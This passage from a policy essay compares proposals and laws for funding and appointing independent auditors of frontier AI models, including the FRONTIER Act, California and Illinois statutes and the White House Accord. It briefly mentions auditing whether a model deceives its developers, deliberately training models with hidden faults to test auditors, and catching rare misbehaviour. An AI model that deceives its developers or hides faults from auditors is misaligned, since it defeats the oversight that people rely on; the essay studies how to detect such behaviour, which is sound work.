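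Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors to a government laboratory partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to their clearinghouse. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could pressure the officials who accredit auditors or decide which auditor to send. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would leave those officials less room to help the company.

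The opt-in fee looks like the weakest part of the plan. Developers that expect a good report will join more readily than those that expect a bad one, so the clearinghouse could end up auditing the companies that need it least. Governments could encourage membership by requiring it of companies that sell to them, or by giving members some protection in court. Without such an incentive, each developer has a reason to stay out and let others pay, as it does with a shared benchmark.

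Back-checks are not among the memo's four main recommendations. Siegel Singh has suggested that evaluators share their results so others can judge the quality of their work. Sharing results would expose weak methods but might miss an auditor who used a sound method and left out the worst findings.

### A pooled fund and a rule against choosing

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed giving a similar role to an independent non-profit. Leading developers would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by the non-profit, which would use it to select and pay the assessors. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million, in the same range as the fees that large American companies typically pay their financial auditors. Six companies would raise $60 million to $300 million. An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, would provide the first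 money and bring in the founding members.

They would also make assessors stop assessing a company after a set period, as Britain requires of listed companies' auditors. Rotation would limit friendships and dependence, but it would also lose what assessors had learned about the company. METR's staff needed time to learn how Anthropic works, and a replacement would have to start from scratch.

Miles Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit he launched in January 2026 to promote independent audits. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that he raised this rule and pooled industry money as two possibilities, but was more confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting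 into dependence on developers' money with weak standards. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of several companies' models.

Brundage's rule would remove most of the pressure on an evaluator that hopes to keep a contract. If somebody else chooses the next auditor and ignores the developer's complaints, a harsh report costs the evaluator almost nothing in future fees. But the fee would have to be fixed before the appointment, because a developer that could bargain afterwards might pay too little for a thorough audit.

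Neither plan removes a developer's control over access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator paid from a pool could have the same fear unless the law guaranteed its access.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would guarantee that access but let the developer choose the tester. It provides for two kinds of outside review.

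A compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. The bill would require one every year from any frontier model developer that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, but the payment terms could not depend on the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

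The larger task is to judge whether the framework is good enough. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to make that judgment. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. It would also have to describe any important limits on its access.

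Licensing is the bill's main protection against lenient IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The department would set rules on conflicts of interest and disclosing where the IVO's money comes from. It would revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

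That exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems. It may also encourage an IVO to list every fault it can think of, since an unnecessary warning does it little harm and a missing one could end its business. Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, likes the bill because it doesn't write one testing method into law and lets licensed verifiers compete to improve theirs. Competition could have that effect if developers wanted rigour, but if they wanted an easy pass, verifiers would compete to be as lenient as their licences allowed.

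The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress's audit office would report every year on the IVO market and on whether IVOs were still independent. These reports would detect a decline in standards but not prevent one.

The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but that the full text was not out by the end of the month. Obernolte had hoped to include the bill in a package for a vote in December, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session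 begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Ted Lieu, a member of the incoming Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Even if the bill were signed in December 2026, developers would probably not have to retain an IVO before the second half of 2028. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first licence to retain one.

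### State laws in California and Illinois

On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on who may audit AI. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as a way to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Neither law requires an audit, despite that article's headline. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate audits that companies carry out to comply with other state laws.

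One of them, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only those on the register may conduct such an audit, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have an interest in the company that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months, which is a short period compared with the careers of people who move between AI companies and evaluators.

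The other law, California's SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher, voluntary status as IVOs, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain an IVO. SB 813 also gives companies a reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can consider that the developer had an audit, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The value of this protection will be uncertain until judges start to apply it.

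The developer still chooses and pays the IVO. California's IVOs will have to report each year on funding sources that bear on their independence, which will disclose conflicts of interest but not remove them. An executive order of 18 September brought forward parts of the timetable, so the state must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place IVOs inside leading developers.

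Illinois has gone further. Its law, SB 315, will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. Under this law too, the developer hires the auditor.

| Measure | Who chooses the tester | Source of the money | Legal status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Fees from developers that opt in | Proposal in a policy memo |
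| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | 0.05% of developers' AI capital spending | Proposal from 2025 |
| Brundage's rule | Anyone but the developer | The developer | Suggestion on social media |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, which must use a licensed IVO if it is very large | The developer may pay its compliance auditor; IVOs must disclose their funding | House bill in committee, with a rewrite under way |
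| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029, audits optional |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Signed; audits compulsory from 2028 |

No enacted measure therefore takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. Compulsory audits can also have little effect for other reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the same group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is just a legal requirement.

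### From chimneys to language models

A clearinghouse could copy Gujarat's central payment almost unchanged. Random assignment would be harder to copy because it depends on having many auditors who can do the job about equally well. Any competent engineer can measure the particulates in a chimney, but only a few groups can investigate whether a model deceives its developers.

Suppose four auditors are available, one with an 80% chance of finding a well-hidden fault and the others with a 20% chance each. Assigning one at random gives a 35% chance of finding the fault. That is better than the 20% chance if the developer would have picked a weak auditor to avoid bad news, but worse than the 80% chance if it wanted the truth and would have hired the best one. Until there are more good auditors, a clearinghouse would do better to match auditors to the work by skill and exclude those with conflicts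 of interest, though this would give its officials more discretion.

Back-checks require something definite to remeasure. A second team can repeat a fixed set of coding tasks and compare its score with the auditor's. Rare misbehaviour is harder to check. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, an honest auditor who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing nothing. A second team that makes another 1,000 has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Nearly a quarter of the time, then, only the second team will see a failure, and the honest auditor will appear to have missed or hidden something. The clearinghouse would need many checks before it could fairly punish anyone.

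Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, but the FRONTIER Act would ask an IVO whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows the right answer to that question. Two honest experts could read the same evidence and disagree. An IVO could also approve dangerous models for years without any disaster to show that it was wrong.

A clearinghouse could partly get around this by testing the auditors. It could have researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, then see which auditors find it. The right answer would be known, as it was for the factories, and auditors who always missed the fault would lose their accreditation. This would measure skill better than honesty, because auditors might recognise the exercise. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

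Developers will also object to letting in auditors they didn't choose, because rivals would pay a great deal for their methods. Inspecting a factory's chimney reveals few secrets by comparison. In 2026, AVERI and Google tried a partial solution by running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, inside a secure enclave. This protected hardware kept Google from seeing AVERI's questions and AVERI from seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

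The encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The separation was incomplete, because Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code. Google received the results privately and published no safety score. The method suits tests that have fixed questions and a grader attached, so it could make back-checks of those tests easier. It is of little use to an evaluator who needs to read internal messages or talk to staff.

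Gujarat's regulator could also act on what the auditors found. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the US commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. California's and Illinois's audit laws don't grant such a power. Without it, more honest audits might still influence customers and investors, but the experiment offers no evidence on that.

### The White House Accord

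The most immediate federal measure is the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. The table lists these deadlines as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

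| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent board members meet and check compliance |

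None of these commitments mentions money. The companies will hire the auditors, so they will presumably pay them too, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The commitments set no minimum fee, create no fee pool and do not bar auditors from doing other business with their clients. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* had already reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

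The deadlines also come without rules on who qualifies as an auditor, which benefits some firms more than others. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is fair. The companies had four weeks to hire somebody in a field short of experienced evaluators. Some may turn to large accounting and consulting firms, which have staff available but are also likely to sell the companies other services or resell their products.

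Hiring an auditor is a much smaller step than completing an audit. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A board committee could therefore review compliance in January before any auditor has reported to it.
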